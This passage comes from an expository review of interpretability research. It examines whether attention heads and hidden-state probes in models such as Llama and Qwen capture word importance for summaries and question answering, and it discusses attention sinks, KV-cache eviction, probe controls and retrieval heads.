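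*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require an attention sink. In one, the model must output the average of the preceding content at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If a head attended to content at the other positions, it could output zero only by shrinking the content's value vectors, and then it would have nothing to average at the trigger. A one-layer model that solves the task almost perfectly must therefore put nearly all its attention on the start token at every other position. In deeper models, at least one layer must do so at some position. A model can solve the task without a sink if it replaces softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to one.

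Sinks also have little to do with meaning. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that they persist in sequences of random tokens. In Llama-2-7B, the attention weight on the first token rises sharply at about layer 2, where that token's hidden state becomes unusually large.

One can leave the start token out of the ranking when comparing it with importance scores, but the ranking then depends on whatever attention is left. If a head gives 0.8 to the start token at most positions, the few positions where it is active largely determine the sums. The apostrophe head would probably rank apostrophes first. This may also distort comparisons between layers. Barbero and colleagues found that the middle layers of Llama 3.1 models attend less to the start token than other layers do, so Llama heads may match importance best there partly because more heads are active.

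A head that puts a high attention weight on a sink isn't always idle. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in image models. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual size, so attending to them changed almost nothing. Others had value vectors of normal size and passed the same information to many positions. The attention patterns looked alike, and only the value vectors and the resulting updates showed the difference. Language models may differ, since these image models have no causal mask.

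A sink can also change the attention map with little effect on the model's answers. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined models that process both images and text. In the models with full attention, removing a sink in the image sent its attention to the sink in the text. This would have changed any ranking based on the attention map, but the answers stayed nearly the same.

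### The same sum in cache eviction

Engineers use the attention a token receives to decide what a model can discard from memory. While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it needn't compute them again. Gu and colleagues give the example of Llama-2-7B, whose cache grows to 128 GB when it handles eight texts of 32,000 tokens at once. Eviction methods shrink the cache by deleting the keys and values of the tokens that seem least important. Researchers then check whether the model still works, which tests the importance measure in a way that comparing it with summaries does not.

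One influential method, H2O, scores each token by the total attention it has received since it entered the cache. This is essentially the sum that Zhou and colleagues used, and it also favors earlier tokens. In one Llama 2 head processing a 3,600-token text, Gu and colleagues found that H2O mostly deleted tokens after position 1,500. *VEDA* (2025) reports the same bias against recent tokens.

As a remedy, Gu and colleagues propose adding up only the attention from the most recent positions, so that each earlier token gets the same number of contributions. In the five-token example, adding the last two rows gives tokens 1 to 4 a total of 0.45 each and token 5 a total of 0.20. Another method, SnapKV, also uses a window of recent positions. Zhou and colleagues could apply this correction to their recorded weights without running the models again.

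Attention does contain useful information about documents once methods correct for such problems. Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, treat attention weights as links between tokens and rank the tokens with PageRank, the algorithm behind TextRank. They also multiply each score by the size of the token's value vector and always keep the sinks. In a test on essays with Llama-3.1-8B, PageRank scores computed from attention were better than random scores, recency, word frequency or direct attention from a single position at predicting which tokens would receive attention later. Deleting tokens by these scores also changed the model's output least.

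The same model averaged 45.4 points on sixteen long-text tasks with its full cache. Deleting 90% of the cache lowered the average to 36.9 with Kim and Park's method and to 33.2 with SnapKV.

But an eviction method can succeed by keeping the prompt, even if it doesn't rank tokens well. In *Random Attention*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason at length before answering. They kept the whole prompt and randomly deleted tokens from the model's own reasoning. Across four models and six tasks, this matched the best method that scores tokens. With random deletion, Qwen3-4B solved 46% of MATH500 problems when the prompt was unprotected and 87% when it was protected. With SnapKV, the same protection raised the result from 70% to 83%. Most of the difference between methods had come from how much of the question each happened to keep.

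Attention scores may still be useful for documents. Reasoning traces repeat information that is needed later, so a random selection usually keeps a copy, whereas an article may state a fact only once. Wang and colleagues say that a score still helps with such facts. But their experiment suggests a control for the chats. One could put the speakers' names first and everything else in random order, and see how close the result comes to 0.769.

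### Attention as an explanation

These problems revive the 2019 dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output. In a reply to Jain and Wallace that year, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter argued that a model may still use its attention pattern even if other patterns could give the same prediction. Kadem and Zheng credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations.

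According to Kadem and Zheng, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg turned the idea of faithfulness into tests for explanations in 2020. Removing the parts that an explanation identifies as important should do a lot of damage, and removing the others should do little. These tests work poorly when parts depend on each other, such as when two heads do the same job.

Goro Kobayashi and colleagues took a different approach in 2020 and corrected the weights themselves. They multiplied each weight by the size of the vector that it scales:

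$$c_{i,j} = a_{i,j}\,\lVert v_j W_O \rVert.$$

Here $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$ and $W_O$ is the matrix that the head applies before adding its result to the hidden state. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of size 0.1, and a name has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of size 2. The sink's contribution is 0.08 and the name's is 0.40, so the name contributes more despite its lower weight.

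Even this leaves out direction, which matters because two large vectors pointing in opposite directions cancel out. *Contribution Weights* (2026) therefore also accounts for how well each value vector aligns with the head's total output. Across several models and tasks, this measure was better than attention-based measures at identifying the tokens that interventions showed to matter. Zhou and colleagues used raw attention weights, so their ranking may miss heads whose contributions match importance better than their attention does.

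Much of the original dispute concerned models that classify texts, but recent work has found similar gaps in models that generate them. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) trained a single artificial input vector to make a model reproduce a long text. The vector drew 20–60% of the attention in intermediate layers, and the model did worse on other tasks. Blocking attention to the vector in the early layers restored the model's abilities, but blocking it in the late layers, where the vector drew the most attention, had little effect. An artificial vector is an extreme case, but the result shows that a layer can attend heavily to something without that attention having much effect on the model's performance.

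By 2026, researchers broadly treat attention as a source of hypotheses that need testing by intervention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) illustrates this standard on several models, including the base version of Llama-3.2-1B. The study first confirmed that its interventions had moved 16–24% of the attention, then tested whether the output changed as predicted. Zhou and colleagues did not intervene on any head, and they name such experiments as future work. Their results show that importance is partly predictable from single heads, but not whether those heads compute importance or affect the summary.

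### Separating content from position and frequency

Word frequency needs a control as much as position does. In *Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2022) examined the most important heads of a BERT model trained to pick summary sentences from news. Some heads attended mainly to other occurrences of the same word, such as from one "photo" to another. Others attended within the sentence or to the neighbouring token. In a model with a causal mask, suppose a head attended only to earlier occurrences of the same word. A word that occurs six times would receive a total attention of 5, with 1 from each occurrence after the first, while a word that occurs once would receive none. This total measures word frequency, so it could match importance just because frequent words tend to be important.

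The easiest control is to score simple rankings the same way as the heads. These should include word position, word frequency and equal attention under the causal mask. Zhou and colleagues tested their probes, but not their attention heads, on models with randomised weights. Heads in such models usually spread their attention almost equally, so scoring them would show what the mask produces by itself.

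Researchers can also calculate how much of a correlation remains once position is taken into account. If $A$ is the attention received, $I$ the importance and $P$ how early a word comes, the partial correlation is

$$\rho_{AI\cdot P} = \frac{\rho_{AI} - \rho_{AP}\,\rho_{IP}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AP}^2)(1-\rho_{IP}^2)}}.$$

For the best head, the correlation between attention and importance, $\rho_{AI}$, is 0.352. If earliness correlated at 0.7 with the head's attention and at 0.3 with importance, the partial correlation controlling for earliness would be 0.21. If those two correlations were 0.8 and 0.4, it would be 0.06. Nobody has published them for this head, though they would be easy to compute from the existing data. The same formula can be used to control for frequency.

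Statistical corrections can miss irregular effects, so moving the content is a stronger test. One could put the paragraph with the main event at the end of an article, have the model write new summaries and record the attention again. If the event's words remain in the summaries but drop in the head's ranking, the ranking depended on position. This test would work better on articles with independent paragraphs than on chats, where reordering can make the replies incoherent.

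Comparing words that occur equally often and at similar places in the same text would control for both frequency and position. Doing this separately for names and for other words would show whether the head does more than pick out people. Choosing the best head on half of the chats, then testing it on the other half and on news, would help show whether it represents importance in general or depends on the layout of chats. If it depends on the layout, it should do well only on chats.

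Another test is to change the task and keep the text. If the instruction asks for the times and places mentioned in a chat instead of a summary, different words become important. The words' positions and frequencies stay the same, provided the two instructions are equally long. A head that tracks importance to the task should rank the chat's words differently under the two instructions.

Frequency is harder to dismiss than position, because a summariser may use it. In the BERT model, the heads that matched repeated words were among those that mattered most for its summaries, as estimated from how strongly small changes to each head would affect the model's error on validation texts. When Li and colleagues built the patterns they had found directly into models, the models became more accurate. If Llama also relies on repetition to decide what to keep, controlling for frequency in the comparison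 would remove part of the mechanism the search is meant to find.

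## Predicting importance from hidden layers

A language model could represent importance in its attention weights, but also in its hidden states, spread over thousands of numbers. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict their word importance scores from the hidden states of six open models. The probes' rankings of the words in a document had Spearman correlations of 0.58 to 0.74 with those scores, compared with about 0.4 for the best attention heads. But the probes, unlike the heads, were trained on the kind of scores they had to predict, and some of their accuracy may come from simpler properties of words, such as whether a word is a name.

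### How the probes work

The target is the same score used for the heads, based on how many of the model's ten summaries contain the word. The input is the word's hidden state. If a word occurs several times in a document, Zhou and colleagues average its hidden states, so each word has one vector and one score per document.

The paper describes the probe in two ways. The introduction calls it linear, but the methods section describes a network with one hidden layer, which computes

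$$\hat{y} = w_2 \cdot g(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

Here $h$ is the word's vector and $g$ is a simple nonlinear function, typically one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A linear probe can only add up evidence, while a hidden layer can also combine it, for example by giving a high score only to words that are both names and early in the text. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which uses probes to detect made-up answers, prefers linear ones because a multilayer probe can itself compute the target. The methods section is more specific and probably correct, so these results need more caution than those of a linear probe.

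Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution $I$ and the predicted one $\hat{I}$:

$$D(I \,\|\, \hat{I}) = \sum_j I_j \log \frac{I_j}{\hat{I}_j}.$$

The divergence is zero if the predicted and true shares are equal. If three words have true shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, predictions of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give a divergence of about 0.03, while predictions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give about 0.27. Underrating an important word increases the divergence the most because each term is weighted by the true share.

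Zhou and colleagues used three probe set-ups. In the layer-wise set-up, each layer has its own probe, which scores every word separately. The all-layers set-up joins a word's hidden states from all layers into one vector, with 34,816 numbers in Llama-3.2-1B and 250,880 in Qwen2.5-14B. The article-level set-up also has one probe per layer, but computes a single loss over all the words of a document, so the probe learns how important the words are relative to each other.

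They trained on 60% of the data, used 20% to decide when to stop, and tested on the remaining 20%. They don't say whether they divided the data by document or by word. Hidden states from the same chat are similar, so a probe trained on some of them could do well on the others without learning anything general. Dividing by word would also leave only about 16 test words per chat, and ordering so few words at random gives an nDCG@10 of roughly 0.5, compared with 0.3 for a whole chat. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids such leaks by never testing a probe on a chain of reasoning used to train it. The article-level probes need whole documents, so the doubt mainly concerns the other two set-ups.

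### How well they predict importance

The article-level probes do best in the middle-to-late layers. On news, their Spearman correlation peaks at layer 9 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B and at about layer 32 of 48 in Qwen2.5-14B. Their nDCG@10 is higher than TextRank's, and 0.1 to 0.2 higher than when the same probes are applied to networks with randomised weights. The gap to the randomised networks is narrower on DECODA, the French call-centre dialogues, where the best result is about 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B.

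Zhou and colleagues tested the layer-wise probes only on the chats and only for the smallest Llama and Qwen models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the best layer was layer 10, with a Spearman correlation of 0.56 and an nDCG@10 of 0.81. The best attention head in the same model scored 0.352 and 0.769. The probe's advantage is therefore mostly in ordering the less important words. Unlike the head, the probe also had the benefit of training on importance scores.

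Joining all the layers hardly helped. For the same model and chats, the correlation rose to 0.58 and nDCG@10 fell slightly to 0.80. This is unsurprising, since each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so later layers can keep much of what earlier ones contain. The table gives the all-layers results for every model.

| Model | Spearman, news | Spearman, chats | nDCG@10, news | nDCG@10, chats |
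|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.664 | 0.580 | 0.835 | 0.797 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.668 | 0.733 | 0.828 | 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.636 | 0.715 | 0.798 | 0.795 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.643 | 0.736 | 0.796 | 0.819 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.648 | 0.739 | 0.818 | 0.827 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.639 | 0.735 | 0.798 | 0.822 |

These results only partly support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that importance is far more predictable in chats than in news. Their attention results fit that conclusion, but for Llama-3.2-1B the probes do better on news in both Spearman correlation and nDCG@10. For the other five models, the probes do clearly better on chats in Spearman correlation but hardly better in nDCG@10, and two of the five score slightly higher on news by that second measure.

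A random order also scores higher on chats than on news. If its nDCG@10 is very roughly 0.3 on chats and 0.15 on news, the scores corrected for chance are about 0.71 to 0.75 on chats and 0.76 to 0.81 on news. The top of the ranking may therefore be at least as predictable in news as in chats.

Ties also lower the Spearman correlation on news. More than half of the words in a news article have a score of zero, and a probe that gives every word a different score can't reproduce those ties. If $t_g$ is the share of words in each group of tied words, the highest possible correlation is about

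$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \sum_g t_g^3}.$$

For Qwen2.5-3B, this gives a ceiling of about 0.88 on news and 0.94 on chats. Dividing the model's results by these ceilings gives 0.73 on news and 0.78 on chats, which halves the gap between the two.

The paper also concludes that model size makes no consistent difference. This holds on news, but on the chats the correlation rises from 0.58 for the smaller Llama model to 0.73 for the larger. Across the Qwen models it rises only from 0.72 to 0.74, although the largest has about nine times as many parameters as the smallest. The Llama models do outperform the Qwen models on news, but the smaller Llama has the worst result on the chats.

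That result may be due more to the scores being predicted than to the hidden states. Each probe predicts its own model's importance scores, and the small Llama's summaries include 78% of the words in a chat, compared with 48–63% for the other models. Many of these words probably got a low score by chance, and no probe can predict their order. One could test this by having the probes for all six models predict the same scores.

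There is little evidence that probes transfer between datasets. Zhou and colleagues applied a Qwen2.5-3B probe trained on chats to one news article. It gave high scores to most of the same words as a probe trained on news, including "Palestinian", "Authority", "criminal" and "court", though its scores were higher overall. The comparison covers only the article's first 50 tokens, and a probe that simply favoured names and formal nouns would have picked out the same words.

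### What a randomised network can predict

Zhou and colleagues took their random-weights control from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a 2009 experiment by Craig Bennett and colleagues, who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, areas of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

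*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats this with a BERT model whose weights are random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and averaged the hidden states of each sentence. Several components of these averages correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, though a correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations. Probes also predicted sentiment better than chance, and this result is harder to dismiss. They probably succeeded because a random network still gives each word its own vector, from which a probe can learn that "wonderful" tends to occur in positive reviews.

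The remedy is to compare a probe with the same probe on random networks, instead of with guessing. If $B$ is the number of random networks and $b$ is how many of them do at least as well as the trained one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}.$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $p$-value is about 0.048. With only one, it is 0.5, which is too high to rule out chance. Zhou and colleagues plot one result per layer for their randomised models and don't say how many random networks they used.

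*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three tasks, each with 100 random networks. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT was far better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer.

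The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160M. The researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. This fell to about 38% after the random layers but rose slightly after the trained layers. By the last layers, the trained model was clearly better than the randomised models.

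Zhou and colleagues randomised all the weights in their control, including the embeddings. For importance, it would be more informative to keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the layers, which would show how much the embeddings contribute to the gain of 0.1 to 0.2. In a trained model, names have similar embeddings, so a probe that has learned to give "Amanda" a high score will probably do the same for "Hannah", even if "Hannah" never appeared in the probe's training data. With random embeddings, the probe can only recognise words it was trained on. Part of the gain may therefore come from the embeddings and not from anything the layers compute.

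The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail, and all four are relevant to these probes:

- The estimate may be unreliable because it varies with the data or the random seed. Zhou and colleagues fixed the seed at 42 and do not report how much the results vary between seeds.
- The kind of explanation may fit badly even at its best. Correlations of 0.58 to 0.74 leave much of the ranking unexplained, though some of that is noise in the scores.
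- Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. A probe that reads importance and one that combines position, frequency and word type could make nearly the same predictions.
- The researchers may have measured something other than what they claim, such as whether importance is predictable instead of whether the network computes it.

Random networks help most with the last of these, because they show how much of the accuracy needs no learning at all.

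### Probes that learn the task themselves

The older control with random labels tests the probe instead of the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

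On ELMo, a language model from before the transformer became standard, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer, the kind that Zhou and colleagues describe, reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The high accuracy of the probe with a hidden layer is therefore little evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

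Limiting the probe's capacity raised its selectivity. When Hewitt and Liang reduced its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 points and accuracy stayed at 97.2%. Using fewer training examples or penalizing large weights could also raise selectivity. Stopping training early, the only such limit Zhou and colleagues mention, had little effect for parts of speech but helped in a harder task on sentence structure.

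A control task for importance would be easy to construct by giving each word a random score from the real distribution and keeping that score the same in every document. If a probe predicted these random scores nearly as well as the real ones, most of its success on the real scores would come from memorising words.

Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words, which helps with both tasks. The probe was also barely more accurate on the second layer than on an untrained network (96.3%), where its selectivity was only 20.6. A small gap between a trained network and a random one, like the gap on the French dialogues, can therefore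 hide a real difference in what the probe relies on.

Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble natural language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a random model. So selectivity can be low because the hidden states identify words clearly, not only because the probe is too powerful. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can describe both the probe and the labels, which penalises complicated probes without having to tune their size.

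### Frequency, word type and position

The probes could be using frequency, partly because of how Zhou and colleagues prepared the data. Suppose the hidden states of a word vary independently around a typical vector $\mu$, with a total variance of $\sigma^2$. The average $\bar{h}$ over $m$ occurrences then has an expected squared length of

$$E\lVert \bar{h} \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

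If $\lVert \mu \rVert^2$ and $\sigma^2$ are both 1, the squared length is 2 for a word that occurs once and 1.25 for a word that occurs four times. So frequent words tend to have shorter vectors, and a probe with a hidden layer can learn to use this difference. The difference also appears in a randomised network, so the control removes part of the effect. Using only one occurrence of each word would remove it entirely, although later occurrences might still reflect earlier ones through attention.

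Hidden states also carry information about position, even in a network with random weights. Such a network spreads its attention almost equally over all earlier tokens, and an average over many tokens varies less than an average over a few. The hidden states near the start of a document therefore differ systematically from later ones. This helps a probe predict importance in news articles, where the important words tend to come early.

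Word type is probably the most useful of the three. Names score high, English function words score low, and hidden states distinguish the two well. In Zhou and colleagues' heatmaps of two documents, the probes give names high scores at nearly every depth. On the chats, the Spearman correlation also changes little over a broad range of layers. If importance depended mainly on a conversation's topic, the early layers would probably do clearly worse, because they contain little context.

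Word identity may also explain the French results. Words like "le" and "de" have high scores, and the same few subjects, such as "bus", "métro" and "client", recur in call-centre dialogues. A probe that memorised these words would do well on any random network that represents different words differently, so the gap between random and trained models would be smaller. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest that importance in these dialogues may depend less on learned patterns.

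The simplest check needs no network at all. For each word, one could take its average importance in the training documents and use that as the prediction for new ones. If $\bar{I}_w$ is this average, one could then train a probe to predict only what is left over in document $D$:

$$r_{w,D} = I_{w,D} - \bar{I}_w.$$

The word "court", for example, is central to a report on a trial and incidental in a profile of a tennis player. Because the word is the same in both articles, its identity can't predict this difference in importance. If a probe still did well on this target, its predictions would have to rely on information that depends on the document, although that could be just the word's position or frequency. Adding position and frequency to the baseline would control for them too.

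### Importance before the end of the document

Because of the causal mask, a probe on a word's hidden state can't use later text. If an article opens with a fisherman who saw a ferry run aground, the hidden state of "fisherman" in the first line is the same whether he becomes the main source for the story or never appears again.

Averaging over occurrences partly solves this. If "fisherman" appears again near the end, the average includes a state that reflects most of the article. If a word occurs only once, near the beginning, a probe can only predict its importance from what usually turns out to be important, such as the people and places in an opening sentence. The model may well have learned such patterns from millions of articles.

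It is not obvious why a network would store even a forecast, since its training rewards it only for predicting the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, show that training can shape a hidden state in three ways:

- Direct learning produces features that help predict the next token.
- Pre-caching produces features that help with later tokens, whose attention heads draw on this state.
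- Circuit sharing produces features that are useful at other positions. The network applies the same weights everywhere, so it computes these features here as well.

The researchers tested this on small transformers. In one task, the first ten tokens were random and the rest repeated the most frequent of them. Knowing which token has been most frequent so far doesn't help predict the random tokens, but a probe could recover this information from the hidden states at those positions. When the researchers blocked pre-caching and circuit sharing during training, the probe did substantially worse. In a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, probes recovered the squares that affected the next move better than those that didn't.

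Hidden layers could come to encode importance in any of these ways. Central people and places help predict what comes next, and tokens later in the story may draw on the states of earlier ones. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found that small models like GPT-2 do little pre-caching, but that it matters more in larger models. In the small models, the features that help with the current token mostly seem to be the same ones that help later. If this also holds for importance, a probe may be combining features that the network computes for ordinary prediction, and the network may never compute importance itself.

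One could measure how much the missing later text matters by giving the model the document twice and probing the second copy, where every token can draw on the whole first copy. In *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on repeated text for tasks such as marking names and events. They compared these with models whose causal mask they had removed, which also gives every token access to the whole text. Repetition did better on average for all seven, by 3.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B but only 0.1 for Gemma2-9B. If importance were also much easier to predict from the second copy, that would be evidence that the hidden states adjust to what the document turns out to be about.

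### Why the middle-to-late layers do best

Zhou and colleagues suggest that importance is most visible in the middle layers because the early layers still process individual words and the last layers prepare the output. This is plausible, because a hidden state may need several layers of attention to gather enough information from other words. In the last layers, the model uses the hidden state of the word "ferry" to predict the next word, so facts about the ferry itself may become harder to recover.

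Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, found a similar build-up in Llama 2. They gave the model a text supporting either a true statement or a false one, followed by a question about the statement, and trained linear probes to predict from the question's tokens which text had come before. In the lower layers, the information was mostly in tokens like "Mike" and "occupation", which name what the question is about. It reached other tokens, such as "What", only in higher layers. The probes did slightly worse in the last few layers of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, but not in those of the two smaller models.

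But the same pattern would appear if the probes relied on parts of speech, which are also easiest to predict from BERT's middle layers. It would help to compare how well probes predict importance, names and parts of speech from each layer of the same model. If all three peaked at the same layers, the peak would be little evidence that those layers represent importance in particular.

The exact peak layer also deserves little weight. If the split was by document, the news results come from only 60 test articles, so chance may partly determine which of the 17 or 49 layers scores best. On chats, the best layer-wise probes were at layer 10 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B but at layer 25 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

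### Removing what a probe has found

The layer where a property is easiest to read may not be the one where it most affects the model's predictions. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing the property from BERT's hidden states. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, deleted the directions the probe used, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

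Deleting information about parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy from 94% to 62%, while deleting random directions lowered it only to 90%. Probes could also predict where phrases begin and end, with 83–85% accuracy against about 59% for guessing, but deleting this information from the last layer did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much the deletion reduced BERT's accuracy (a correlation of 0.085), though six is too few to say much. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, deleting part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, while probes could predict parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers.

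The deletion itself can cause damage. To remove the grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional hidden states. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that deleting as many random directions did more harm than the targeted deletion, so the harm could not be attributed to losing grammatical information. A simpler method, which uses the differences between the average hidden states of each class, needed to delete only 41 directions. This lowered accuracy from 94% to 79%, while deleting 41 random directions made almost no difference.

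The same procedure would work for importance. One could divide the words into high-scoring and low-scoring groups, delete the difference between the groups at the best layer, and have the model write its ten summaries again. Probes for names and parts of speech would have to keep working after the deletion. Otherwise, the summaries might change only because the model had lost track of which words are names.

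## Heads that find the passage a question needs

When a model answers a question about a document, importance depends on the question, as with the ferry captain's experience. This kind of importance is easier to measure than importance for a summary, because annotators can mark the passages that contain the answer. Researchers can then check which attention heads pick out those passages, and can change the question while keeping the text the same. They have found small sets of heads that rank passages better than keyword search and several purpose-built search models. There is much less evidence that the model needs these heads to answer.

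### Heads that copy

Wenhao Wu and colleagues identified the first such heads, which they called retrieval heads, with a test known as "needle in a haystack". They hid a short statement in a long irrelevant text and asked a question that only this statement answers. A head copies a token if, while the model writes that token in its answer, the head attends most strongly to the same token in the hidden statement. If $a$ is the set of tokens in the statement and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, the head's score is

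$$\text{copying score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap a|}{|a|}.$$

A head that copies nine of twelve tokens scores 0.75. Later work commonly puts retrieval heads at about 5% of a model's heads.

The score misses heads that help find a passage without copying from it. For example, a model asked whether the captain was experienced could answer "yes, very", which repeats nothing from the text. The test is also artificial, since a statement unrelated to the surrounding text is easier to spot than the right passage among several similar ones.

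### Attention from the question

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, changed both the score and the test material. They put the passages first and the question last, and measured how much attention the question gives to the relevant passages. If $q$ is the set of question tokens, $D^*$ the set of relevant passages and $a^h_{i,j}$ the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$, the score is

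$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{d \in D^*} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in d} a^h_{i,j}.$$

A score of 0.3 means the question's tokens give the relevant passages 30% of their attention on average. The question comes last, so all its tokens can attend to every passage. The causal mask therefore doesn't favour early passages, although it does when researchers add up the attention from all positions.

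The researchers averaged each head's score over a small set of questions and kept the heads that scored highest. For long documents they used 70 questions from LongMemEval, a test about long chat histories. For web search they used 128 from Natural Questions, a set of search queries with answers in Wikipedia. They kept 16 heads in the smaller models (out of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B) and 32 in the 70B model. Three separate samples of 128 questions had at least 50 of the top 64 heads in common.

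To rank new passages, Zhang and colleagues average the attention each passage receives from the question in the selected heads. They then subtract the attention each passage receives when they replace the question with "N/A", which leaves the part that depends on the question.

They tested this on further LongMemEval questions, with chat histories of about 115,000 tokens, and on CLIPPER, where the model checks claims about whole books. They measured recall@k, the share of relevant passages ranked in the top k. With Llama-3.1-8B, recall@5 on the chat histories was 85.6%, compared with 57.5% for the keyword method BM25 and 63.9% for Stella, a trained search model. When the model answered from only the top passages, its accuracy on both tests was over 10% higher than with the full text.

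The heads are also useful for re-ranking, in which a fast method finds candidate passages and a more accurate one reorders them. On eleven datasets from BEIR, a collection of search tests, BM25 supplied 200 passages per query with an average nDCG@10 of 38.4 (out of 100). Reordering them with Llama-3.1-8B's selected heads raised this to 49.7, while asking the same model to write out rankings of small batches of passages gave 46.3. With the 70B model, written rankings scored higher than the heads (51.9 against 50.1) but took more than 200 calls to the model.

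The next table compares sets of heads within the same models. The researchers shuffled the BEIR passages for this test so the heads could not benefit from BM25's order.

| Heads used | BEIR nDCG@10, Llama-3.1-8B | LongMemEval recall@5, Llama-3.1-8B | BEIR nDCG@10, Qwen2.5-7B | LongMemEval recall@5, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 37.5 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 42.8 | 73.2 | 22.6 | 67.1 |
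| 16 copying heads | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| 16 query-focused heads | 47.5 | 85.6 | 31.9 | 83.2 |

Even 16 randomly chosen Llama heads slightly outperform BM25 on the chat histories, which means many heads carry some information about relevance. Selecting among them matters because it removes noise.

Zhang and colleagues credit both the new score and the more natural examples, but most of the gain on BEIR came from the score. Using it with the old hidden-statement test raised Llama's result from 43.4 to 46.8, and switching to Natural Questions added only another 0.7.

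### Penalising attention to the wrong passages

A head can get a high query-focused score even if it attends more to a wrong passage than to the right one. Suppose head A gives 0.30 of its attention to the right passage and 0.50 to a wrong one, while head B gives them 0.20 and 0.02. A scores higher, although only B ranks the passages correctly.

Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, therefore compare the right passage $d^+$ with a set of wrong ones $D^-$. If $s^h(d)$ is the attention that passage $d$ receives from the question in head $h$, then

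$$S(h) = \frac{\exp(s^h(d^+)/t)}{\exp(s^h(d^+)/t) + \sum_{d \in D^-} \exp(s^h(d)/t)}.$$

The temperature $t$ sets how much small differences affect the score. With $t = 0.1$, head A scores 0.12 and head B 0.86. The researchers used 1,000 examples from Natural Questions, each with one right passage and 49 wrong ones that a search model had found similar to the question. They kept only eight heads per model.

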